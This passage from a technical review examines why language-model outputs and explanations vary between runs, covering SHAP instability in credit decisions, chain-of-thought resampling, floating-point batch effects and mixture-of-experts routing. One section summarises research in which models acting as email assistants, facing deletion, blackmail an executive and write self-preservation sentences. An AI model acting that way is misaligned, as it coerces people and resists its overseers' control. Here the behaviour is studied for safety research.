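The closest published case to the refused loan is a study by Hwang and colleagues of repeated runs of SHAP, which doesn't involve a language model. To estimate how much one fact about an applicant contributes to a prediction, SHAP fills in other facts with values from a sample of past applicants, so a new sample can change the estimates. In one example, a model predicts with high confidence that an applicant is a bad credit risk. One run of SHAP lists the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three factors. A rerun for the same model, applicant and prediction lists none of these, and instead gives savings, the checking account and credit history.

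How often the leading factor changes between runs depends on the data. With a neural network and samples of 100 past applicants, the leading factor differed in 43% of the comparisons between runs on Give Me Some Credit, a large credit dataset. On the smaller German Credit dataset, the usual leading factor kept first place in 96% to 97% of runs. The estimated contributions often changed very little, but when two factors contribute almost equally, a tiny change is enough to reverse their order. The overall numerical change can therefore be small even when the top reasons change. Reasons also varied for applicants whose predictions were far from the borderline.

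Van den Bulck and colleagues describe a pipeline that uses SHAP to choose the reasons for a decision and a language model to put them into words. For any lender that works this way, the reasons can change between runs before they reach the language model. A lender that reruns only the letter-writing step will miss that variation.

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4.1's reasoning on versions of the same medical question that differed in the patient's pronouns in *MEDEQUALQA*. The average embedding similarity was above 0.8. They read some of the least similar pairs, at around 0.73, and found cases where the diagnosis stayed the same but the model cited a different symptom as the reason for it, or added or dropped a treatment step. Because the prompts differed, the pronouns may have caused some of these changes and ordinary sampling others.

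### One chain of thought as one draw

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that one chain of thought is not enough to show how a model reached its decision, because it is a single draw from the distribution of chains that the same prompt could have produced. A sentence may look decisive in the one chain that someone reads, although the model would usually have made the same decision without it.

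Their main test uses a scenario from earlier safety research. A model works as an email assistant at an invented company and reads that an executive is about to delete it. Other emails reveal that the executive is having an affair. Some chains of thought end in blackmail, and some of those contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." Macar and colleagues wanted to know whether such sentences contribute to the blackmail. They collected 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models and treated each sentence as follows:

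1. Keep everything before the sentence and delete the rest.
2. Let the model continue from that point 100 times, and have another model sort each outcome into one of six categories, from accepting the deletion to explicit blackmail.
3. Select the continuations in which the replacement sentence means something different from the original, judged by embedding similarity.
4. Compare their outcomes with the outcomes when the original sentence stays in place.

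The size of the difference is the sentence's importance:

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(outcome | S replaced) ‖ p(outcome | S kept) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

A deleted idea often comes back a few sentences later, which makes it look less important than it is. Macar and colleagues therefore search each new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If the match is close enough, they resample from there, and they repeat this until the idea no longer comes back or they reach a limit. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. A second importance score uses only continuations in which the idea never returns.

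Before this correction, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. Afterwards, sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing the executive with a threat, had a clearly larger effect than the rest. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their importance was 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a shift from 60% to about 57%. Macar and colleagues conclude that these sentences work more like rationalisations than causes. They leave the question open because a model's internal computation could involve something like self-preservation that doesn't appear in the text.

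They also tested the common shortcut of editing a chain of thought by hand to see whether the decision changes. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or from a different chain by the same model. They also had the model write many possible next sentences at the same point and picked those with the intended meaning. The inserted sentences changed the rate of blackmail very little on average, while the resampled ones had larger effects and in some cases eliminated it. The model's immediate reactions differed less. It changed its plan after 67% of the resampled sentences and 65% of the handwritten ones, but it ignored 11% of the resampled sentences and about 25% of the handwritten ones. When an edit has no effect, the reason may therefore only be that the sentence didn't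 fit the text around it.

An influence that the text never mentions can be spread across a whole chain of thought. In another experiment, multiple-choice questions included a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." Macar and colleagues took 40 chains that followed a wrong hint without mentioning it, copied their opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so it couldn't be traced to a single sentence.

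In the test most like a lending decision, a small model, Qwen3-8B, decided whether to interview job applicants. Macar and colleagues chose eight prompts on which its answers varied, with an average of 46% in favour. They generated 500 chains of thought for each prompt and resampled once from every sentence. Sentences that called a previous job more senior than the vacancy, or mentioned that the applicant was bilingual, made a refusal more likely. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a refusal 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. When the researchers changed only the applicant's name, to suggest a Black woman or a White man, the model also changed how often it used the sentences that made a refusal more likely. Comparing many chains revealed this difference, although the chains almost never mention race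 or gender.

A lender could apply the method to its letters. It would keep the text up to "We refused your application because of your" and have the model finish it 100 times. If the model has a 33% probability of naming the applicant's job next, it will usually do so in 24 to 42 of the continuations. The count would show how likely the model is to give that reason, but nothing about the scoring program, which made its decision before the model wrote the letter. Doing the same for every sentence of a ten-sentence letter takes 1,000 continuations, and Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation as the method's main limitation.

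### Different but true, stable but false

Explanations that differ between runs can both be accurate. The scoring program in the invented case uses late payments, the debt share and card balances, so a letter that cites the first two and a letter that cites late payments and card balances both name factors it used. The letters contradict each other only if both are meant to give the two most important reasons, ranked by the same method. The method matters because accurate methods can rank factors differently, as in the example from Shanklin and colleagues.

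*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, says that repeating a request to the same model should produce the same explanation. Different models that make the same prediction need not share an explanation, because one event can have several valid reasons, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, recommends building a set of explanations instead of relying on one. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula and trained several models that all predicted them well. SHAP gave somewhat different results for each model, ranking past delinquencies above credit use for some and below it for others.

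Li's argument is about what data can reveal about the world. If several models fit equally well, the data alone can't determine which one matches the true pattern. A refused customer has a narrower question, since one particular program rejected the application and its inputs are known. The existence of other good models doesn't make time in the current job a reason for that program's refusal.

Disagreement between runs is good evidence of error when the answers can't all be true. If six of ten letters state that the time in the job lowered the score and four state that it played no part, at least four letters are wrong, and in this case the six are wrong. Agreement doesn't show that the letters are right, because all ten could be wrong. The *LUMOS* score has the same limit because it counts agreement on a wrong answer as fully consistent.

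Several of these studies found errors that persisted from run to run. Before Hu and colleagues trained their model and gave it the research summary, its explanations in most trials attributed every risky trip to the same two factors. Hwang and colleagues made SHAP much more consistent by replacing the sample of past applicants with a few typical profiles. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, the top three factors then differed substantially from those computed with all past applicants in 78% to 90% of comparisons. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested whether models can state what change to an input would have reversed their own decision. It concludes that these explanations are unreliable, and sampling at temperature 1 made little difference to the overall results.

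Giving different models the same explanation can lead them to the same wrong answer. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), Pal, Bau and Singh gave five models the same chain of thought for medical calculations, with any stated answer removed. Agreement between the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%. Their average accuracy never exceeded 40%, so at least 26 percentage points of the 66% agreement were on wrong answers.

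The lender's assistant could likewise give the eight months in the current job as the reason in every letter, even if the scoring program doesn't use time in the job. Rerunning the assistant wouldn't reveal this mistake, but checking one letter against a list of the program's inputs would.

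## Rounding and batching: why outputs differ even at temperature zero

Two runs can produce different letters even at temperature zero, where there are no random draws, because the server may calculate slightly different logits for the same prompt. The differences come from rounding, which on most servers depends on how many other requests are running at the same time.

### Addition that depends on order

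Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a format keeps three. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which the computer rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010

The exact answer is 1008, and the computer has rounded correctly at every step in both cases.

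Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format with two to three decimal digits of precision, so the example is close to practice. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give a real case in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In BF16, 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1.0 comes to 1.0078 when added from left to right, but to 1.0 when the 0.0027 is added last. In FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven digits, both orders give the same result, although other sums still depend on the order. The effect grows with the number of terms. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, Horace He reports that adding eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

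### Why the order changes

A GPU divides a calculation among many cores that work at the same time. According to the older explanation for differing outputs, each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions depends on the order in which the cores finish, which can change between runs. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, attributing the order to the scheduling of parallel threads.

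Thinking Machines Lab quotes their passage and argues that it misses the real cause. Some GPU programs add numbers in the order that cores finish, but the kernels that compute a language model's logits from a prompt almost never do. There are usually enough separate sums for each core to have its own. When a kernel divides one sum among several cores, it can combine the partial totals in a fixed order with little loss of speed. As a check, the lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got the same bits every time.

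Later tests with whole models, all using greedy decoding, gave the same result. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) ran every test text alone twice before running it in a batch, and the most likely token never differed between the two solo runs. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), rerunning 60 prompts in the same way changed none of the outputs, while processing prompts in groups of four changed 104 of 150 outputs within 128 tokens.

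### From server load to a different word

If the same calculation always gives the same result, something about the calculation must differ between runs. Thinking Machines Lab traces the difference to the batch:

1. The server's load sets the batch size. At a busy moment the host may compute the lender's request together with 31 others, and at night it may compute it alone.
2. The batch size determines how a kernel splits its sums. Each number that a layer produces is typically a sum of thousands of products. In a large batch there are enough sums to keep every core busy, so one core can add up a whole sum. In a small batch many cores would sit idle, so the kernel divides each sum among several of them.
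3. The split changes the rounding. A core that adds up 1000 + 4 + 4 on its own gets 1000 in the three-digit format. If one core has the 1000 and another has the two 4s, the combined total is 1010.
4. The small differences pass through the remaining layers and shift the logits.
5. If the two highest logits are almost equal, the shift can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks the other token.

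The batch can affect rounding in other ways. Xin and colleagues point out that server software also uses quantities such as the number of tokens in the batch to choose which kernel to run, and with what settings. If the server still has its calculations for the lender's standard instructions stored from a previous letter, it may also group the sums differently than if it had to process the whole prompt afresh.

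A system is batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same result whatever else is in the batch. In terms of the formula for the letter's text, this means that for any two batches

F(prompt, draws; model, setup; batch 1) = F(prompt, draws; model, setup; batch 2)

Most servers don't have this property, although they are deterministic in the narrower sense that they would return the same outputs given exactly the same set of requests. This doesn't help the lender much, because it can repeat its own request but not everyone else's. In most models, the other requests affect the lender's output only through their number and length, not their content.

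Batch invariance can fail on any type of processor, but rounding doesn't make failure inevitable. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that Apple's graphics software gave bit-identical results for sizes and formats where Nvidia's did not.

### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

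All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The 992 texts split further at later tokens, as no single version accounts for more than 78 of them.

The lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which are slower but add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 texts were identical. Changing the kernels was enough to remove the variation, which is strong evidence for the lab's diagnosis. The experiment is weaker evidence about how much other outputs vary, because it used one prompt and one model. That model is a mixture of experts, a design that can amplify small rounding differences.

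### How close a near-tie has to be

The size of the shift depends mainly on the number format. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, predict the next token at 32,640 positions in fixed texts, once with each text alone and once in a batch of 32. They measured how much the gap between the top two logits changed between the two runs.

| Format | Smallest shift above zero | 99.9% of shifts are no larger than | Positions where the top token changed |
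|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.000001 | 0.000055 | 0 |
| FP16 | 0.0078 | 0.047 | 45 |
| BF16 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 320 |

FP16 is also a 16-bit format, but it has three more bits for significant digits than BF16, so its steps are 2³ = 8 times finer, and the smallest shifts differ by exactly this factor. At about half of the positions, the gap didn't change in either 16-bit format because the error was too small to reach the next step.

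In the loan example, the logit for "late" was 0.5 higher than the logit for "short". A shift that large would be very rare even in BF16, at least in this model, but a lead of 0.1 could be reversed. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one BF16 run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run they had 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model wrote "have". The logit gap in the first run was 0.125, which is a single BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

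Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured how often batching changes tokens in five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. On maths and programming problems, it changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of the tokens, counting only positions where the texts had been identical up to that point. In four of the models, the two competing tokens were always among the top three candidates. In the fifth, a reasoning model, one of the tokens was outside the top 50 in about 10% of cases.

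Even rare flips can affect most texts, because each text contains many tokens. If each token in a 250-token letter had an independent 0.5% chance of flipping, 71% of letters would contain at least one flip. Yuan and colleagues suggest that rounding errors also accumulate as a model writes a long chain of thought. Chu and colleagues looked for this build-up and found none. The distance between the model's stored internal values and those of a reference run stayed constant until the first flip, then suddenly grew at least 12-fold. Correcting only the flipped tokens, an average of one to two per text, made the texts identical. Long texts therefore seem to diverge more often because they contain more near-ties.

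A test that uses only one prompt length or batch size can miss the problem. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that in BF16, batching changed the gap at about 54% of positions in 384-token texts when the batch size was 8 or 16, but at none when it was 32. In 512-token texts, batching changed it at no position for any of these batch sizes. A lender that tested its assistant with prompts of one length might see perfect agreement, then lose it after adding a passage to the prompt.

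### Other hardware and other formats

The order of additions also changes when a host moves a model to different machines. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU (Nvidia's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The outputs of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied most. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the set-ups was 9 percentage points in BF16. The length of its answer to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, its accuracy and answer lengths were the same on every set-up.

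The 9 points come from a small test, where each problem is worth 3.3 points. On 500 other maths problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1 point. The texts varied much more than the scores. In BF16, more than 90% of the 500 answers differed somewhere between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On AIME, two models that answer without a long chain of thought varied by less than 2 points in accuracy and by about 120 to 210 tokens in answer length.

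Changing only the number format can change the text. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware. The two formats gave different outputs for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and test. A log that records the model and GPU but not the number format is therefore incomplete.

It is less clear which batch sizes cause the most variation. Yuan and colleagues saw more in small batches. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical shift was almost the same for batches of 2 and 64. Their results for 16, 32 and 64 were identical, which suggests that the kernels added numbers in the same order for all three. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt gave the same output alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but in a batch of 8 the output differed from the 58th token onwards. The studies used different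 models, hardware and measures, and a kernel can switch methods at almost any batch size, so a lender has no good reason to assume that a quiet server is safer than a busy one.

### Why a fixed seed doesn't help

Rounding also affects sampling above temperature zero, even if two runs use the same seed. Fu, Martínez and colleagues studied this in *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026), using token probabilities instead of finished texts. They gave four open models ten multiple-choice questions, each in a batch with 1 to 15 other randomly chosen questions, and repeated this 50 times on each of four types of processor. They compared the probabilities of the top ten tokens at each step until the texts first differed.

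For about 90% of these probabilities, the highest and lowest values in the 50 runs were less than 0.01 percentage points apart. For roughly 1%, the difference reached 5 points. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and largest for those between 0.2 and 0.8. This pattern held for all the models and processors, and for versions of one model ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

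The logits themselves varied by similar amounts whether a token was likely or unlikely, so the pattern comes from the softmax. If a token has probability p and its logit shifts by a small amount Δz, its probability changes by about

Δp ≈ p(1 − p) Δz

A shift of 0.1 in a token's logit changes a probability of 0.5 by 2.5 percentage points but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.1 points. The shift therefore has a noticeable effect only when the model has several likely tokens to choose from.

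A fixed seed can't prevent this, because the boundaries between the tokens' stretches still move. If rounding raises the logit for "late" by 0.1 at temperature 1, the boundary between "late" and "short" moves from 0.547 to 0.571, and about 2.5% of draws fall between those values and pick a different word. The same shift wouldn't change the word under greedy decoding, because "late" leads by 0.5 in logits. Rounding can therefore change the output wherever several tokens are plausible when sampling with a fixed seed, but only at near-ties with greedy decoding.

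Many servers instead draw tokens with Gumbel-max sampling, which Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe in *DiFR*. The software adds a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. The seed fixes the random numbers, so a small shift in the logits changes the token only when the two highest totals are nearly tied. This is more robust than laying the probabilities end to end, where a change in one token's probability moves the boundaries of others. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) compares the methods using two programs that compute slightly different probabilities for the same model. At positions where the choice was open, the programs picked different tokens 3.7% of the time with the end-to-end method and 1.6% with Gumbel-max, using shared random numbers in both cases.

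When Karvonen and colleagues recomputed texts with the original seed, more than 98% of the tokens matched. Their method computes each token from the original text before it, so one mismatch can't cause others the way it can in an ordinary rerun.

### Changed wording and changed answers

Most of these differences affect only the wording. In the test in which Xin and colleagues saw 33 of 1,319 answers change with the server's load, the text changed for 790 problems. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, found a similar gap in older models. They sent the same multiple-choice questions to each model ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. The results for GPT-4o show how much depends on the task:

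| Task | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 99.6% | 36.8% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0% |

Across the models and tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs. Longer outputs agreed less often, which would follow if each extra token is another chance of a near-tie. Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause because the models ran on other companies' servers, but one of the models, Llama-3-8B, became deterministic when they ran it on their own GPUs without the usual optimisations, such as batching.

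Hosted models that judge other models' answers are also not fully stable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate at which verdicts flipped between repeated trials from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Most of GPT-4.1-mini's instability therefore remained without random sampling. The flips at temperature 0 affected 7 of 29 questions, one of which had a flip rate of 50%.

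In Khatchadourian and Franco's test on bank filings, three other models gave identical answers less often at temperature zero than the two small ones did. The share was 75% for Llama-3.3-70B, 56% for Mistral Medium and 12.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that larger models are inherently less repeatable and recommend models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work. Five models with 16 runs per condition can't establish that size is the cause, because the models differ in many other ways. Fu and colleagues found no effect of size on the probabilities in models of up to 12 billion parameters. They expect models to differ mainly in how often more than one next token is likely and in how long their answers are.

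A refusal letter has no single final answer to compare, so whether a flip matters depends on where it happens. In most near-ties, the competing tokens lead to the same content in different words, as with Feynman's birthplace. But if "short" and "high" have almost equal probability when the model reaches the second reason, traffic on the host's server can determine whether the letter cites short time in the job or high debt. Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run could be used to estimate how likely rounding is to change a text. They did not test such an estimate, but a lender whose host returns the probabilities could at least check whether any near-ties occurred at the words that name the reasons.

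## Mixture-of-experts routing

Many large language models, including the one that Thinking Machines Lab used for its Richard Feynman test, are mixtures of experts (MoE). In these models, each layer has many sub-networks and uses only a few for any one token. When two sub-networks are almost equally suitable, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the layer uses. Some people have also suspected that this design adds randomness of its own, which could change the lender's letter even on a server whose arithmetic never varied.

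### How an MoE layer works

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to the list of numbers that represents each token, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. An MoE model replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that several of the studies below use, has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and uses eight experts in each layer for any one token. It therefore uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, which takes much less computation than running an ordinary ("dense") model of the same size.

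Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, set out the calculation for this family of models. Let x be a token's list of numbers when it reaches the experts. The router multiplies x by a matrix W of learned weights, which gives one score for each expert:

s = xW

It keeps the k experts with the highest scores. Call this set S. A softmax over their scores gives each chosen expert a weight:

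gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where i is in S and the sum runs over S

The output is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts compute, with Eᵢ(x) for the result from expert i:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over S

Some models apply the softmax to all the scores before selecting experts. Li (2025) notes in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* that this doesn't change which experts are selected, because the softmax keeps the scores in the same order.

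### A near-tie between two experts

Suppose k = 2 and the three highest scores are 2.310 for expert A, 1.874 for B and 1.873 for C. The router picks A and B. The exponentials of their scores are 10.07 and 6.51, so A has a weight of 0.607 and B has 0.393.

Now a disturbance lowers B's score by 0.002, to 1.872, and the router picks A and C instead of A and B. C's weight is 0.392, almost the same as B's was, but about 39% of the output now comes from a different network. If, for one number in the output, A computes 1.0, B computes 0.5 and C computes −0.8, the weighted sum falls from 0.80 to 0.29. If C's score had been far lower, the router would have kept B, and the same disturbance would have changed the sum by only about 0.0002.

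The disturbance in this example is smaller than the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers, which is 0.0078 for values between 1 and 2. BF16 would store both 1.874 and 1.873 as 1.875, so the choice of expert would depend on how the software breaks ties.

A small disturbance can only replace the lowest-scoring of the chosen experts, whose weight is at most 1/k. This limit is 50% when k = 2 but 12.5% when k = 8, as in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so one swap in that model changes less of a layer's output than in the example. However, a swap can happen in any of the model's 48 layers. A swap in an early layer also changes the input to every later router, and attention carries the change over to later tokens.

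### Is routing random?

Ordinary top-k routing makes no random draws. The same x and W give the same scores and therefore the same experts. But x may differ between runs, because rounding can depend on the batch.

The idea that routers choose at random has some basis in how researchers have trained them. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues described a layer that added random noise to the router's scores during training, which helped spread the tokens over more experts. That noise affects what a model learns, but the finished model can run without it.

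Li replaced the standard deterministic routing in a trained model with random routing, one layer at a time. The router was more likely to draw higher-scoring experts, and a temperature controlled how evenly it spread its choices. In the first two layers, this greatly reduced accuracy. In most of the middle and later layers, a temperature of 0.3 left accuracy almost unchanged and brought the model's confidence closer to how often it was right. A host that used such a router would have to record the seed for the router's draws as well as the seed for choosing tokens.

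Expert capacity limits are a more serious reason for doubt. Some systems cap the number of tokens that an expert accepts from a batch, so that no processor gets overloaded. A common rule is

capacity = f × k × T / E

where T is the number of tokens in the batch, E is the number of experts and f allows some slack. With 64 tokens, eight experts, k = 2 and f = 1.25, each expert accepts 20 tokens. If 23 tokens choose expert B, three of them don't get a place, and the software either skips that part of their calculation or sends them to another expert. Which three miss out depends on the system's rule, such as their position in the batch.

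A token in the lender's letter could lose its place this way because another customer's request contained many tokens that suited the same expert. This would happen even with exact arithmetic, and batch-invariant kernels wouldn't prevent it. With a capacity limit, the content of other requests matters as well as their number and length. The outcome still isn't strictly random, because an identical batch would displace the same tokens.

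How a system applies the capacity limit can change expert choices more than rounding does, at least in training. In *MoE Pretraining*, Xin (2026) trained the same small models repeatedly with the same data and seed. When a change affected only the rounding, 0.06% to 0.10% of expert choices differed after 16 training steps. When Xin applied the limit to each machine's share of the batch instead of the whole batch, 3.36% differed. Xin compared the models with the limit switched off, so the 3.36% reflects differences in what they had learned, not how often a live server displaces tokens. Xin also notes that many production models drop no tokens.

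### The conjecture about GPT-4

In 2023, users noticed that GPT-4 gave different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports in *你有没深入想过,什么造成了GPT-4的输出很随机?* ("Have you ever thought about what makes GPT-4's output so random?") that someone asked OpenAI staff about this at a developer meeting. The staff said they were confused too, and suggested a bug or some variation in optimised floating-point calculations. Users had asked the same question about Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, in 2021.

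On 4 August 2023, the developer Sherman Chann offered another explanation in a blog post. According to a summary, Best of AI's *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023), Chann argued that the variation came from processing requests in batches in an MoE model, not from a bug or floating-point inaccuracy. A Google DeepMind paper on a different kind of MoE layer inspired the argument. As evidence, Chann reported that GPT-4's outputs varied considerably more than those of other OpenAI models. He also speculated that GPT-3.5-turbo might be an MoE model.

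This evidence fits two explanations, both of which assume that GPT-4 was an MoE model. If the model had capacity limits, other customers' tokens could have displaced a user's tokens. If it had none, rounding differences could have changed the choice of expert when scores were nearly tied, which would also make its outputs vary more than those of a dense model. Counting different answers can't show which explanation is correct, and OpenAI did not describe GPT-4's architecture when it released the model.

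Chann was right that a request's path through an MoE model can depend on the rest of the batch, but the claim that floating-point error isn't the cause of the variation between runs has held up less well. Thinking Machines Lab made all its outputs from Qwen3-235B identical by using batch-invariant kernels, which changed only the order of additions and left the routers in place. If routing had been an independent source of variation, some outputs should still have differed. The result also suggests that no capacity limit was displacing tokens in that test, but it can't rule one out for GPT-4 in 2023.

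tianpan.co's *The Deterministic Seed Your Provider Treated as a Hint Not a Contract* (2026) still gives the older explanation, that tokens compete for expert slots, and applies it to current models. This explanation holds for a server with a capacity limit, but a server that drops no tokens has no slots to compete for. Customers can't find out which kind of server they are using without asking the host.

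### How often the choices change

The best measurements come from research on reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make good answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with one program, the inference engine, and compute the adjustments with another, the training engine. Both load the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

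Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 maths problems on the inference engine SGLang. They passed the same texts through the training engine Megatron and compared the experts that the routers chose. About 10% of the choices differed, counting one choice per token and layer. For 94% of tokens, the choices differed in at least one layer, and on average they differed in about six of the 48 layers. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of differing, more than 99% of tokens would have had at least one difference, so some tokens seem more stable than others.

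*Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two other engines, vLLM and HuggingFace Transformers, on an older and smaller model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. Across 6,000 positions in generated texts, the engines selected different sets of experts in an average of 3.69 of the 24 layers. They selected the same sets in every layer at only 8% of positions.

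Yu and colleagues also measured how much each token's logit differed between the engines, after adjusting for shifts that affect all tokens equally. They looked at the 256 most likely tokens at each position and used a dense model for comparison.

| Model and position | Standard deviation of the shifts | Shifts larger than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.079 | 0.003% |
| MoE, same experts in all layers | 0.240 | 4.5% |
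| MoE, different experts in at least one layer | 0.343 | 10.4% |
| MoE, different experts in seven or more layers | 0.457 | 18.5% |

The shifts grew with the number of layers where routing differed, but they were already three times the dense model's where routing matched at every layer. Yu and colleagues suggest that routing differences at earlier tokens may be responsible, since attention would pass their effects on to later tokens. They couldn't test this, because routing had matched at every earlier token for only 0.25% of tokens. They conclude that routing is a major amplifier of the differences but not their only source.

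Shifts of this size could change the wording of a letter. In a larger sample of about 12 million tokens per model, the log-odds of the token in the text, ln(p / (1 − p)), moved by more than 1 for 1.13% of tokens in the MoE model and 0.028% in the dense one. In the loan example, "late" has a probability of 0.55 at temperature 1, and a move of 1 would change that to 0.31 or 0.77. At the MoE rate, a 250-token letter would contain about three tokens with a shift that large. Most of these shifts would probably have no effect, because a probability close to 1 stays close to 1.

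Neither study compares two runs on one server. Two engines use different kernels for many operations, so their rounding differs almost everywhere. A single server uses the same software both times, and if it also groups the sums the same way, nothing changes. Its rate of changed choices could therefore be well below 10%. The published figures are a better guide to what would happen if the host switched server software.

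Quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory, changes far more routing choices. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) compared Qwen3-30B-A3B in BF16 with a version that had 4-bit weights. On average, the highest-scoring expert changed for 31% of tokens, and the set of eight selected experts changed for 87%. The router kept its original precision, so the changes must have come from errors in its inputs. In a related check, 18.6% of token probabilities moved outside 0.8 to 1.2 times their original values. The test covers only one model and one task.

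### Flips begin at near-ties

Xin compared 80 training runs of models with 25 to 117 million parameters. The runs differed in ways that shouldn't matter, such as how many processes shared the work or a change to the last digit of a single weight. The expert choices that flipped were the ones with the smallest gap between the last expert chosen and the first one left out, as expected if near-ties are the reason small disturbances change the choice of experts.

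Early in training, a flipped routing choice had a smaller gap than an unflipped one in 97% to 100% of random pairs. After 16 steps, the typical gap was 380 to 700 times smaller for choices that had flipped. Later, choices with large gaps also flipped, but by then the models' weights had drifted apart, which can't happen on a server that runs a finished model.

Xin also varied the number of experts while keeping the model's total and active size the same. Xin counted a choice as a near-tie if the gap was less than 1% of the spread of the token's scores. The last two columns compare the models at the end of training, after a change in how Xin divided the work. The output difference is relative to the effect of a new random seed.

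| Experts (chosen per token) | Near-ties | Choices that differ | Output difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (2) | 2.7% | 68% | 0.80 |
| 16 (4) | 6.6% | 94% | 0.81 |
| 32 (8) | 11.9% | 100% | 0.85 |
| 64 (16) | 23.3% | 100% | 0.81 |

With more experts, near-ties became much more common, but the models' predictions didn't diverge more. Xin suggests that many small experts are largely interchangeable. The weights are consistent with this, because the lowest-scoring of 16 chosen experts carries at most 1/16 of the total. Each row comes from one seed and one changed layout, so the small differences in the last column mean little.

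In these runs, the dense model's output difference was only 0.12 in FP32, while the MoE model's was about 0.8 in both FP32 and FP16. Higher precision helped the dense model because its errors stayed small. In the MoE model, an error in the last digit was enough to flip a near-tie between experts, and training then amplified the effect. Training no longer amplifies errors in a finished model, so these runs don't show how much FP32 would help on a server.

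### A robust router with fragile choices

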